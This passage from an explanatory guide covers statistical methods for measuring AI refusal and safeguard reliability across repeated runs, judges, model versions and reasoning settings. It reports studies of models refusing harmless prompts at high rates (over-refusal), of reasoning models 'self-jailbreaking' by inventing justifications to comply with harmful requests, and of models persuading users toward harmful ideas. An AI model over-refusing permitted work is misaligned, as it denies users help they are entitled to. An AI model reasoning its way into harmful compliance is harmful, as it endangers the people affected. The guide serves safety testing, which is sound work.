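These results don't show that the rate stayed the same either. The exact 95% confidence interval is 3% to 38% for 3 refusals in 20 runs, and 0% to 17% for none in 20. With 20 runs in each group, it takes 5 refusals against none to bring *p* below 0.05. With 40 runs in each group and the same proportions, 6 refusals against none, *p* would be about 0.03.

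### Why repeated runs count for less than new prompts

Running 100 prompts five times each gives 500 responses, but these provide less evidence about how the model treats harmful requests in general than single responses to 500 different prompts would. If a model refuses a prompt once, it will probably refuse it again. The within-prompt correlation, *ρ*, measures how similar the outcomes are across runs of the same prompt. It is 0 if runs of the same prompt are no more alike than runs of different prompts, and 1 if all runs of each prompt end the same way.

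*GYROval* (2026) credits the survey statistician Kish with the standard adjustment, called the design effect. For *K* runs per prompt, it is:

design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*K* − 1)

With *K* = 5 and a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4. Dividing 500 by 3.4 gives about 147, so the 500 runs carry about as much information as 147 independent ones.

How much this matters depends on the claim. Suppose the model refused in 90% of the 500 runs:

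| Claim | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| The refusal rate on similar prompts in general | ±4.8 percentage points |
| Calculation that wrongly treats all 500 runs as independent | ±2.6 points |
| The refusal rate on exactly these 100 prompts | ±1.7 points |

The last margin is the smallest because its claim covers only the prompts tested, so the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty. It suits a tester who runs the same prompts on two model versions, but someone who wants to describe a whole category of harmful requests needs the first margin. Many reports give a margin without specifying which claim it applies to.

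The tester can calculate the first margin without knowing *ρ*. Miller recommends averaging the runs for each prompt and calculating the standard error from those averages. The standard error is the standard deviation of the averages divided by the square root of the number of prompts, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error. With fewer than about 50 groups, methods that adjust for clustering tend to give margins that are too narrow, a problem that *GYROval* also mentions.

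A test with zero failures needs separate treatment, because the averages are then identical and the calculated margin is zero. If none of the 500 runs failed, the upper bound on the failure rate for those 100 prompts is 0.6%. For similar prompts in general, it is about 2% if the correlation is 0.6, but the tester can't estimate the correlation from data without failures. The tester can avoid assuming a value by counting each prompt once, which gives a bound of 3% for 100 prompts without a failure, whatever the correlation.

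### Choosing between more prompts and more runs

Miller splits the uncertainty of an average score into variation between prompts and variation between runs of the same prompt:

variance of the estimate = (*V*(between) + *V*(within)/*K*) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of prompts. Adding prompts reduces both parts, while adding runs reduces only the second. With 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.6, going from one run per prompt to five raises the effective number of independent runs from 100 to 147. More runs could not raise it above 167.

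Running each prompt more times is still the only way to find failures that it produces occasionally. The table shows the effect of dividing 500 runs among prompts in different ways, assuming a refusal rate of 90% and a correlation of 0.6. The last column is the chance of catching a failure on a prompt that fails in 10% of runs.

| Prompts × runs | Effective number of runs | Margin for similar prompts | Chance of catching the failure |
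|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 1 | 500 | ±2.6 points | 10% |
| 250 × 2 | 313 | ±3.3 points | 19% |
| 100 × 5 | 147 | ±4.8 points | 41% |
| 50 × 10 | 78 | ±6.7 points | 65% |
| 25 × 20 | 40 | ±9.3 points | 88% |

To estimate an overall rate, the tester should use as many different prompts as possible and run each at least twice to see how much the answers vary. To find out how reliably the model refuses a few especially dangerous requests, the tester should run each of those many times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) found that failure estimates settled after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. That is enough for common failures, but 50 runs without a failure still leave an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate.

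A small pilot can help a tester decide whether to repeat prompts or add new ones. If five runs of each pilot prompt nearly always agree, the rest of the budget should go on new prompts. If they often disagree, extra runs are more useful. A tester who then repeats only the prompts that failed should report those runs separately, because adding them to the main results would inflate the failure rate.

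New prompts help only if they differ in substance. Miller found that the correct standard error for one reading test was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent, because many questions shared the same passage. Twenty versions of one harmful request pose the same problem, so the tester should treat them as one group when calculating the standard error.

### Why a majority label hides rare failures

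Some testers run each prompt several times and record only the most common result, which shows what the model usually does. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt in 5% of runs, the majority of three runs will be harmless about 99.3% of the time. Yet someone who tried the prompt 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Using more runs makes the majority result more stable, but also makes it more likely that the recorded result will miss the failure.

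Larsen's recommendation of at least three runs per prompt has the same limit because it is based on agreement with the majority. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs 29 runs if the prompt fails 10% of the time, 59 if it fails 5% of the time and 299 if it fails 1% of the time.

In Larsen's data, at least one run ended in compliance for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt. Larsen expected compliance within five attempts in 69% of those. The other 31% failed less often, and a majority label would have recorded none of those failures.

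Broadwater compared 3 runs per prompt with 100 on the same set of about 90 prompts at temperature 0. For all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower with 100 runs, partly because each prompt had more chances to fail. A count of failure-free prompts therefore can't be interpreted without the number of runs. A tester should publish the full counts for each prompt, such as 17 refusals, 2 partial answers and 1 harmful answer in 20 runs.

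### Measuring the judge's errors

An inconsistent judge can make a stable model look unstable. To check for this, Larsen looked at prompts whose five answers at temperature 0 were identical, character for character. The judge still gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. The judge's inconsistency therefore accounts for at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. Testers can run a similar check by sending the same saved responses to the judge twice.

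A judge can also be consistently wrong, so testers compare its labels with those of another judge or a person. The percentage of agreement can be misleading when most responses are refusals. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89.1% of labels, but with labels distributed as theirs were, about 71% agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa (*κ*) corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

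The agreement score is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Larsen's judges had a score of 0.62, and Llama's overall flip rate was 32% with one judge and 27.3% with another.

Zhou and colleagues checked their judge more thoroughly. A person labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's labels, and the two agreed well on unsafe compliance (*κ* = 0.86). A second judge model, from a different company, then labelled 250 responses. The two models agreed 95.2% of the time, but *κ* was only 0.67. One labelled 21 responses unsafe and the other 19, so they agreed on just 14 of the 26 that either flagged. Because their totals were almost the same, the overall rate was more reliable than the label on any one response.

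The definition of failure can matter as much as the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sent prompts 100 times and scored the answers partly by searching for typical refusal phrases. By that measure, every request succeeded at least once, but some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent. In Broadwater's results at temperature 0, Gemma 3N's failure rate was 4.2 times that of GPT-OSS-20B when only harmful answers counted as failures, 11.4 times when every non-refusal counted too, and 2.5 times when gibberish also counted.

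If a tester knows how often the judge errs, the rate can be corrected. Let *s* be the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) presents a correction of this kind:

corrected rate = (raw rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 1% of answers are harmful, it will flag about 2.9% of all answers, and roughly two-thirds of those flags will be wrong. Correcting for these error rates brings the estimate back to 1%. When failures are rare, people should read every flagged answer, plus a random sample of the others to estimate how many harmful answers the judge missed.

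The corrected rate needs its own margin of error, because *s* and *f* are estimates too. If the 2% came from 4 wrong flags among 200 harmless answers, the true value of *f* could plausibly be from 0.5% to 5%. The true rate of harmful answers could then be from zero to about 2.6%, even before counting the uncertainty in *s* and in the raw rate.

A tester who only wants to know whether the rate is below a limit can adjust the limit instead, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. With the same judge, a 5% limit on harmful answers becomes a 6.4% limit on flagged answers (0.02 + 0.88 × 0.05 = 0.064).

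*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying one set of judge error rates to two models can make the worse one look better, with high apparent confidence. The judge may grade one model's style of answer less accurately than the other's, as happened with Qwen 2.5 and Llama in Larsen's check. To compare two configurations, a tester should have people label a sample of responses from each and estimate the judge's error rates separately.

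## Comparing model versions and deciding which old results still hold

When a provider releases a new version of a model, anyone with test results for the old one has to decide whether to rely on them or test again. The most direct evidence comes from sending the same prompts to both versions and comparing the answers to each one. Software engineers call this regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change to see whether anything has broken. Published comparisons of AI models have found both large improvements and large declines, sometimes within a few months and under the same product name.

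### How to compare two versions

The tester should change only the model version and keep the prompts, judge, system prompt, tools, reasoning setting, temperature, access route and filters the same. If the new version no longer accepts one of the old settings, the result reflects both the new version and the changed setting, and the report should say so.

The old version needs at least two runs per prompt, because random sampling makes some prompts give a different result even when the model hasn't changed. Comparing the two runs shows how many do. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this comparison a null test, because two samples of the same model should show no real difference.

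*SafeStart* (2026) shows how much results can vary even when the model has not changed. It tests a way of running models with less computation by using fewer of their internal parts, and measures the effect on 472 harmful requests. The researchers also reran the unchanged models with the prompts in a different order. In 84 of these comparisons across seven models, the share of harmful answers changed by up to 2.75 percentage points, even though the models always picked the most probable token. A tester who saw a 2-point rise after an update and had no reruns for comparison could easily blame the update.

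Testers should choose the prompts before seeing either version's results. Suppose a model fails on a prompt half the time, and the tester includes that prompt because it failed once. The same model will refuse it in half of later runs, so a new version can look better even if it isn't. Prompts that attackers wrote against the old version create a similar bias, as in OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

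A comparison of two versions should include only prompts scored under both. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes software that revises a model's safety instructions and rejects any revision that makes the results worse. After a platform error lost one response, the software recorded a rise in unsafe answers from one in 90 to one in 89 and rejected the revision. The researchers then changed the rule to compare only prompts scored under both versions.

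Refusal, harmful compliance and over-refusal need separate scores, so the test has to include harmless prompts as well as harmful ones.

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out when the same judge rates the model before and after a change, unless the judge can't detect any of the change. However, an update can make the judge less reliable. Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two judges disagreed mostly about answers with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a safety warning followed by compliance. If the new version gives answers like these where the old one refused outright, the judge's error rate for the old version no longer applies.

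### A worked example with 400 prompts

Suppose a tester sends 400 harmful prompts to an old and a new version, once each, and gets these invented results:

| | New version refuses | New version does not refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version refuses | 340 | 32 | 372 |
| Old version does not refuse | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Total | 352 | 48 | 400 |

The refusal rate falls from 93% to 88%. Let *b* be the 32 prompts that only the old version refused, *c* the 12 that only the new version refused, and *N* the total number of prompts. Then:

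fall in refusal rate = (*b* − *c*)/*N* = 20/400 = 5 percentage points

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*)/*N* = √43/400 ≈ 1.64 points

The 95% interval is the fall plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.8 to 8.2 points. Treating the paired results as two separate samples would widen the margin from ±3.2 to ±4.0 points. Without pairing, a tester would need about 60% more prompts to get a margin of ±3.2 points.

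McNemar's test checks whether flips in both directions could be equally likely:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = 400/44 ≈ 9.1

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and 9.1 corresponds to *p* ≈ 0.003. *SafeStart* uses the exact form of the test, which is better for small counts and gives *p* ≈ 0.004 here.

The versions differ on 44 prompts, or 11% of the total, which is more than the 5-point fall in the refusal rate suggests. If 22 prompts had flipped in each direction, the two refusal rates would have been identical despite those 44 differences.

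Some of these flips are probably chance. Suppose a second run of the old version differs from the first on 30 prompts, 15 in each direction. Sampling alone then produces about 30 flips, so most of the 44 may be unrelated to the update. The net loss of 20 refusals is harder to attribute to chance, since 30 random flips would typically shift the total by only five or six. The new version should have a second run too, because it may be less consistent than the old one.

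To find out where the safeguard really weakened, the tester can take the 32 prompts that only the old version refused and run each one ten more times on both versions. The original runs should not be counted, because the tester used them to select the prompts. If the old version refuses a prompt ten times out of ten and the new one refuses it twice, the safeguard has clearly weakened on that prompt.

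Whether the new version is less safe depends on what it does instead of refusing. Suppose 20 of the old version's 28 non-refusals were harmful, but only 14 of the new version's 48. Harmful compliance would then have fallen from 5% to 3.5%, and the lower refusal rate would be no cause for concern. If 40 of the 48 were harmful instead, harmful compliance would have doubled to 10%.

An average can also hide a failure on one topic. If the 400 prompts cover four categories of 100 each, a 20-point fall in one category and no change in the others would produce the same 5-point fall overall. Results for each category can show where the fall occurred, but checking more categories makes a false alarm more likely. With ten independent categories and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Dividing the threshold by the number of categories keeps the overall chance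 to about 5%.

### Early evidence from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, keeping the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1. The share of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% in March to 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's share rose from 2% to 8%.

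These models are now of historical interest, but the study also shows how a score can mislead. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Half of the test numbers were prime, and the June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite. Giving the same answer every time would score 50% on such a test, so the fall largely reflects a shift towards answering "composite". Safeguard tests have the same weakness unless they include harmless prompts, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful ones.

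### Ford and colleagues' comparison of eight models

In February 2026, Ford, Van Doren and Dix published a much larger comparison, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. They sent 726 adversarial prompts to four models and later to their successors. Half were text only, and the other half were matching versions that included an image. People rated each response for harm on a five-point scale and marked generic refusals, such as "I can't help with that", as default refusals. The study collected 82,256 ratings.

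The table gives percentages of ratings, calculated from the counts in the study's appendix.

| Older and newer model | Harmful to any degree | Moderately harmful or worse | Default refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19.2% → 26.6% | 15.2% → 12.7% | 62.8% → 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 10.7% → 19.1% | 5.7% → 8.2% | 12.9% → 1.4% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62.4% → 54.9% | 53.4% → 43.4% | 2.1% → 0.8% |
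| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 38.6% → 33.9% | 30.9% → 26.9% | 31.1% → 40.0% |

Default refusals almost disappeared between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but most of GPT-5's answers were still harmless. A tester who counted only refusals would have reported that the safeguard had collapsed.

Whether GPT-5 did better or worse than GPT-4o depends on how harm is defined. Ford and colleagues counted any rating above "not at all harmful" as a successful attack, including "mildly harmful", which they define as having a minor, negligible impact. GPT-5 did worse by that standard, but better if only moderate or greater harm counts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than its predecessor by either standard.

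The main text of Ford and colleagues' study probably gives the wrong attack success rates for the older models. It gives 6.7% and 4.3% for GPT-4o, with and without images, and less than 3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Those rates would imply rises of about 21 percentage points for GPT and at least 16 for Claude, but Ford and colleagues report rises of 8% and 10%, by which they mean percentage points. The appendix gives 19% for GPT-4o and 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which match the reported rises. The rating counts also support the appendix, although they put Claude Sonnet 3.5 closer to 11%.

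The paper also describes the Claude models as having the highest default refusal rates in both rounds, but according to its appendix, GPT-4o refused most often in the first round and Qwen Omni in the second.

The format of the prompt made a large difference. According to the appendix, from GPT-4o to GPT-5 attack success fell from 30% to 26% with text-only prompts but rose from 9% to 27% with images, so a tester who used only text would have reported a small improvement.

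The study's design leaves some doubt about what caused these changes. Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones, and the statistical analysis lists 29 raters, so apparently nobody rated both. A difference between the two groups of raters could therefore look like a difference between versions, especially for mild harm. Each model also answered each prompt only once, so the study can't show how many prompts would have flipped without an update. The 82,256 ratings are also much weaker evidence than that many independent ratings would be, because they all concern the same 363 pairs of matching prompts.

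### Three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro

In their study of harmful persuasion, Kowal and colleagues tested three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro: previews from 25 March and 6 May 2025, and the release of 17 June. Google replaced the version available through its API twice while the researchers were working on the test. The researchers compared all three on a slightly older set of topics because they already had the earlier versions' results for it.

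The May version often tried to persuade people to accept extremely harmful ideas. In two categories, physical violence and the sexual assault of minors, the June version did so about 50 percentage points less often. Each category has 20 topics in the study, so 50 points is about ten topics. Chance is unlikely to explain a change that large. If 13 topics had improved and 3 had worsened, the exact McNemar test would give *p* ≈ 0.02.

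Kowal and colleagues had disclosed their earlier results to Google and credit the improvement partly to their research. The timing is consistent with that, but Google may have had other reasons to retrain the model. Either way, the May result would have badly misrepresented the June version, although both were called Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Behavior can also change substantially between versions with similar numbers. Claude Opus 4 attempted persuasion on about 30% of the most harmful topics and Claude Opus 4.1 did so on almost none, although Kowal and colleagues describe the tests of the newer model as preliminary.

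### Stability within model families

Al Hasan and Biswas reach a more reassuring conclusion. In their May 2026 audit of 21 open models, refusal and harmful compliance varied less within model families than between them. They suggest that, for the generations they tested, a single version represents its family reasonably well as long as the developer's safety training keeps the same aims.

The table shows how often the models refused harmless prompts on four benchmarks. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates among three generations of Qwen models with 7 billion parameters.

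| Benchmark | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen, 7B models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | 10.38% | 11.12% | 3.67% | 0.26% | 0.80–2.91% |
| ToxiGen | 6.62% | 17.08% | 8.61% | 1.99% | 2.67–3.32% |
| XSTest | 9.78% | 4.22% | 3.78% | 0.67% | 0.44–3.11% |
| BOLD | 8.87% | 2.80% | 0.53% | 0.01% | 0.03–0.20% |

The ranking of the smaller models is consistent. On every benchmark, all three small Llama models refused more harmless prompts than any of the Qwen models. Refusal rates are much less stable. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, over-refusal fell by two-thirds on OR-Bench and by half on ToxiGen.

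The largest Llama model, Llama-3.3-70B, doesn't fit the pattern. It refused fewer harmless prompts on OR-Bench than any of the three small Qwen models. It also gave unsafe answers to 4.36% of the benchmark's harmful prompts, compared with 0.46% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Statistical support for family stability is limited. The data cover only a few generations of Llama and Qwen, and the differences between the two families were not significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance). The harmful-compliance figures also depend heavily on the judge. Llama-3.1-8B's rate on ToxiGen was 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other.

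These results justify using an older version to predict roughly how its successor will behave and to decide what to test first, but not reporting the old refusal rate as the new one. The audit also covers only open models, English prompts and temperature 0, so it provides no direct evidence about GPT, Claude or Gemini. Their providers can change filters as well as the model, and Ford and colleagues found very large changes in two of those families.

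### What would justify keeping an old result

To apply an old refusal rate to a new version, a tester needs evidence that the rate has changed by no more than some small amount, *ε*. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough. If the worked example had used 100 prompts with the same proportions, the new version would have stopped refusing 8 and started refusing 3. The 95% interval for the fall in the refusal rate would run from −1.4 to 11.4 percentage points, which is compatible with both no change and a serious decline.

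An equivalence test deals with this problem. The tester chooses *ε* before seeing the results and accepts the versions as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval lies between −*ε* and +*ε*. *SafeStart* sets *ε* at 3 points. In the 400-prompt example, the 90% interval is about 2.3 to 7.7 points, so the new version fails. With 22 flips in each direction, the interval would be ±2.7 points and the new version would pass.

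The number of prompts needed rises steeply as the limit gets smaller. The table assumes that 11% of prompts flip, as in the example, and that each prompt is run once on each version.

| Largest acceptable change | Prompts needed if the measured change is exactly zero | Prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing when the true rate is unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 120 | 380 |
| 3 points | 330 | 1,050 |
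| 1 point | 3,000 | 9,400 |

The limit has to suit the risk. A 3-point change may be acceptable for a refusal rate of 90%, but the same limit would allow a harmful compliance rate of 1% to quadruple. For rare and dangerous failures, it usually makes more sense to test the new version from scratch and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate.

When a new model version passes an equivalence test, that supports keeping only the old result that the tester compared. Similar refusal rates don't show that harmful compliance is unchanged, and a similar overall average can hide changes within categories. The effect of a setting may also differ between versions. Chen and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised the March version's accuracy on the prime-number test by 24.4 points, but barely changed the June version's.

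Prompts that got harmful answers from the old version are still worth trying early on the new one.

### What to retest after a change

How much to retest depends on what changed:

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New model version, or an alias that now points to one | Rerun all harmful and harmless prompts |
| Fine-tuning (further training) of the same model | Rerun all prompts, including topics unrelated to the new training |
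| Filters or account rules only | Repeat the tests with filters on; results for the model alone still hold |
| New host, numerical precision or other change in how the model runs | Rerun a random sample; repeat the full test if the sample does not show equivalence |
| New judge or new instructions for the judge | Relabel the saved responses; no new runs needed |
| New attack method, with no change to the system | Add new prompts; old results still describe the old prompts |
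| No announced change, but an alias or website that the provider can update silently | Rerun a small random sample on a regular schedule |

Fine-tuning calls for a full retest because its effects can spread far beyond the new material. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, and it had a much larger effect than correct advice. Retesting only medical questions could have missed these changes. A single score across all the questions would also have missed them, because they were concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour. Kaplan induced the changes deliberately, so the results don't show how often ordinary updates have such effects.

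A partial retest should use a random sample from every category. Rerunning only the old failures would miss prompts that the old version refused and the new one answers, which are the most important failures for a regression test to find. A tester who also reruns the old failures should count those results separately.

Even a random sample can miss a moderate decline. With the flip rates in the example, a test needs about 340 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point fall in refusals. A sample of 50 or 100 can reveal a very large fall, but finding none doesn't justify reporting the old version's precise refusal rate for the new one.

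Testers should also prepare for the next update by saving two runs of each prompt while the current version is still available, so that they have a measure of its normal variation.

### The EU's "similarly safe" exemption

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lets some evidence carry over between models. According to the European Commission, its Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few providers whose models pose systemic risk under the AI Act. The chapter's chairs drafted it assuming this would mean about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement in *AI Act Documents*.

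Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must arrange independent external evaluations of their models, with two exemptions, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or that it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Similarity is judged partly by whether the models perform comparably on benchmarks. Companies must also publish summaries of their safety reports when this is needed to reduce risk, but the *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that "similarly safe or safer" models are exempt.

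Similar scores on capability benchmarks are weak evidence that a safeguard still works, because those benchmarks may not measure refusal at all. Paired results on harmful and harmless prompts, with a limit on acceptable change set in advance, would be much stronger evidence. The code requires companies to keep detailed safety records for at least ten years, so the old results should still be available for comparison.

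## Testing each reasoning setting

Users can often change how much a model reasons before answering without changing the model version. Some models have a switch that turns reasoning on or off, others have effort levels such as low, medium and high, and some systems choose the amount for each request. In one published test, moving from low to high effort raised the share of safe responses by almost 70 percentage points, but in other tests, turning reasoning on made harmful answers more common.

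### How a setting can change a refusal

With reasoning off, the model starts its answer straight after the prompt, so whether it refuses depends largely on the first few tokens. With reasoning on, it first writes a chain of reasoning, *r*, and then bases its answer on both the prompt and the chain. The probability of a refusal is an average over all the chains it might write:

*p*(*c*, *x*) = Σ *P*(*r* | *c*, *x*) × *P*(refusal | *c*, *x*, *r*), summed over all chains *r*

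Suppose half of the likely reasoning chains for a prompt lead to a refusal and half to a harmful answer. The model then refuses in 50% of runs. Under another reasoning setting, 80% of the chains might lead to a refusal, so the refusal rate would rise to 80% even though the model's weights are the same.

Longer reasoning might strengthen a safeguard by giving the model room to work out what a request is for and compare it with its safety rules. Some developers train models to do this. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss-20b with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety policies before it answers. But longer reasoning might also weaken a safeguard by giving the model more chances to find a justification for helping.

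### More effort when the harmful aim is not stated

The strongest support for more reasoning comes from *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026), which tested gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b at three effort levels. The prompts did not state the harmful aim, so the model had to infer it from the material it received. Some prompts also contained thousands of tokens of unrelated text. The table shows the share of responses that the researchers counted as safe.

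| Model | Added text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16,000 tokens | 7% | 60% | 76% |

Without added text, most of the benefit came from moving from low to medium effort. The further rise from 91% to 92% between medium and high could easily be chance. Each figure for gpt-oss-120b averages three types of prompt based on the same 100 harmful requests, and even 300 independent prompts would leave a margin of error of about ±4.5 points on the difference. With 64,000 tokens of added text, high effort was clearly better than medium, but more than a third of the responses were still unsafe.

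These figures measure how many responses were counted as safe, not how many were refusals. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5, and Fu and colleagues counted only a 5 as unsafe, meaning that the response completely fulfilled the harmful aim. A response that scored 4 could contain clearly prohibited material and still count as safe, so the true refusal rates may be much lower.

Higher effort may have helped gpt-oss-20b by making it more likely to recognise a harmful aim. Its reasoning averaged 311 characters at low effort, 1,949 at medium and 3,884 at high. From low to high effort, the share of responses in which the model failed to recognise the aim as harmful fell from 72.7% to 13.0%. At high effort, another 10.0% of responses gave a warning and then complied. The researchers caution that these observations don't prove that better recognition caused the whole improvement.

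More reasoning effort may matter less when a request is openly harmful. When the researchers stated the harmful request openly in the context, gpt-oss-120b gave safe responses 98% to 100% of the time at its default setting, which leaves almost no room for improvement. A tester who uses only openly harmful requests could find no difference between medium and high effort and wrongly conclude that the setting doesn't matter.

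The study's main comparison of 15 models used each model's default reasoning setting. For gpt-oss-120b, those results average 91% without added text and 40% with 64,000 tokens of added text, the same as its medium-effort figures. At low effort, the same model scored 72% and 12%, but someone who read only the main comparison would not learn this.

### How early the outcome is settled

If more reasoning helps because the model deliberates, the outcome should often change during the reasoning. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that it seldom does. They tested four open models of moderate size (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b) on 2,500 harmful prompts from benchmarks chosen for difficulty, and on a separate set of harmless prompts.

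The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the classifier ranked the two correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and the type of prompt. The first word alone was a far worse predictor. The model's internal state therefore contains much of the information about the outcome before the model has written any visible reasoning.

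They also cut chains of reasoning short at various points and sampled eight final answers from each. With only 20% of the reasoning, the eight answers almost always agreed with one another. Their average variation was below 0.2 on a scale where 1 is an even split between refusal and compliance and a 95 to 5 split is roughly 0.2.

Between 15% and 34% of reasoning chains switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the final answer. A tester who reads a chain that weighs both sides therefore shouldn't assume that the weighing determined the answer.

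Although the classifier could predict outcomes early, the prompt alone may not always decide them. The classifier made mistakes, and an average over thousands of prompts can hide a smaller group whose outcomes vary between runs. To study that group, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected the prompts from their larger experiment for which different reasoning chains led to different outcomes but answers that followed the same chain agreed. They then regenerated the reasoning ten times from each successive sentence to see where the outcome became fixed.

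The two models in the study behaved differently. In a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's output), the first sentence often fixed whether the model would comply or refuse. Of two opening sentences with almost the same meaning, one could lead it to comply consistently and the other to refuse consistently. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome was settled more gradually. A lower effort setting might therefore end that model's reasoning before the outcome is settled, although the study didn't vary the effort level.

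Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach a model to imitate the form of deliberation without its full function. They warn that findings from distilled models may not apply to models trained differently. The two models also differ in size, so the comparison can't show that distillation caused the difference.

Even a small effect from reasoning can matter a great deal to a tester. Ri and colleagues compared the same models with reasoning on and off, using 32 responses per prompt in each setting. The majority result stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, so up to 30% changed from refusal to compliance or the reverse. The researchers present this as evidence that reasoning has little influence, but a change of that size between two model versions would be a good reason to discard the old results.

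With reasoning on, gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more, which fits the results from Fu and colleagues, but the other three models tended to comply more. No model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts.

### When reasoning leads to a harmful answer

Experiments also support the worry that a model can reason its way into helping with harmful requests. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied nine open models that developers had trained to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code. Before this training, the models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of the 313 harmful prompts in a standard benchmark. Afterwards, they did so for 60% to 95%, even though the training material was harmless.

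In many of these cases, the reasoning included a justification the user had not given, such as assuming that the request had a legitimate purpose. The researchers call this self-jailbreaking. In more than 85% of the reasoning chains that contained it, the model had also recognised the request as harmful, so the models had not simply lost the ability to identify harmful requests.

However, this kind of justification explains only part of the rise, since it appeared in about 20% to 60% of the unsafe answers, depending on the model. The researchers also found that the training had made one model, S1.1-7B, more compliant in general. When they strengthened that model's internal representation of harm just after a justification, it refused more often. This is better evidence that the reasoning contributed than the text of the chains alone.

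The study does not measure the effect of a reasoning setting. It compared models before and after training, so their weights differ, and it fixed the length of the reasoning at 500 tokens. To isolate the setting, the researchers would have needed to run the same trained model with reasoning on and off. Its rates of unsafe answers also cannot be compared with those from Fu and colleagues, because Yong and Bach set the threshold at 2 on a five-point scale rather than 5.

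The problem also appears to depend on training rather than on reasoning itself. Adding only 50 examples of reasoning about safety to one model's training data raised its refusal rate on safety benchmarks above 95%.

### Why harmless prompts change the ranking

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026), an anonymous paper submitted to the COLM 2026 conference, shows how much over-refusal can change a comparison. It evaluates models on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that look sensitive, and combines the results into one score:

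calibration = refusal rate on harmful prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts

A model that refuses all harmful prompts and no harmless ones scores 1. A model that refuses everything scores 0.

OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini refused 96% of the harmful prompts, the third-highest rate among 17 models. But it also refused 49% of the harmless ones, so it ranked 16th on calibration, with a score of 0.47. GPT-4.1 Mini, which doesn't write out its reasoning first, ranked seventh for refusing harmful prompts, at 90%, but first on calibration, with a score of 0.83.

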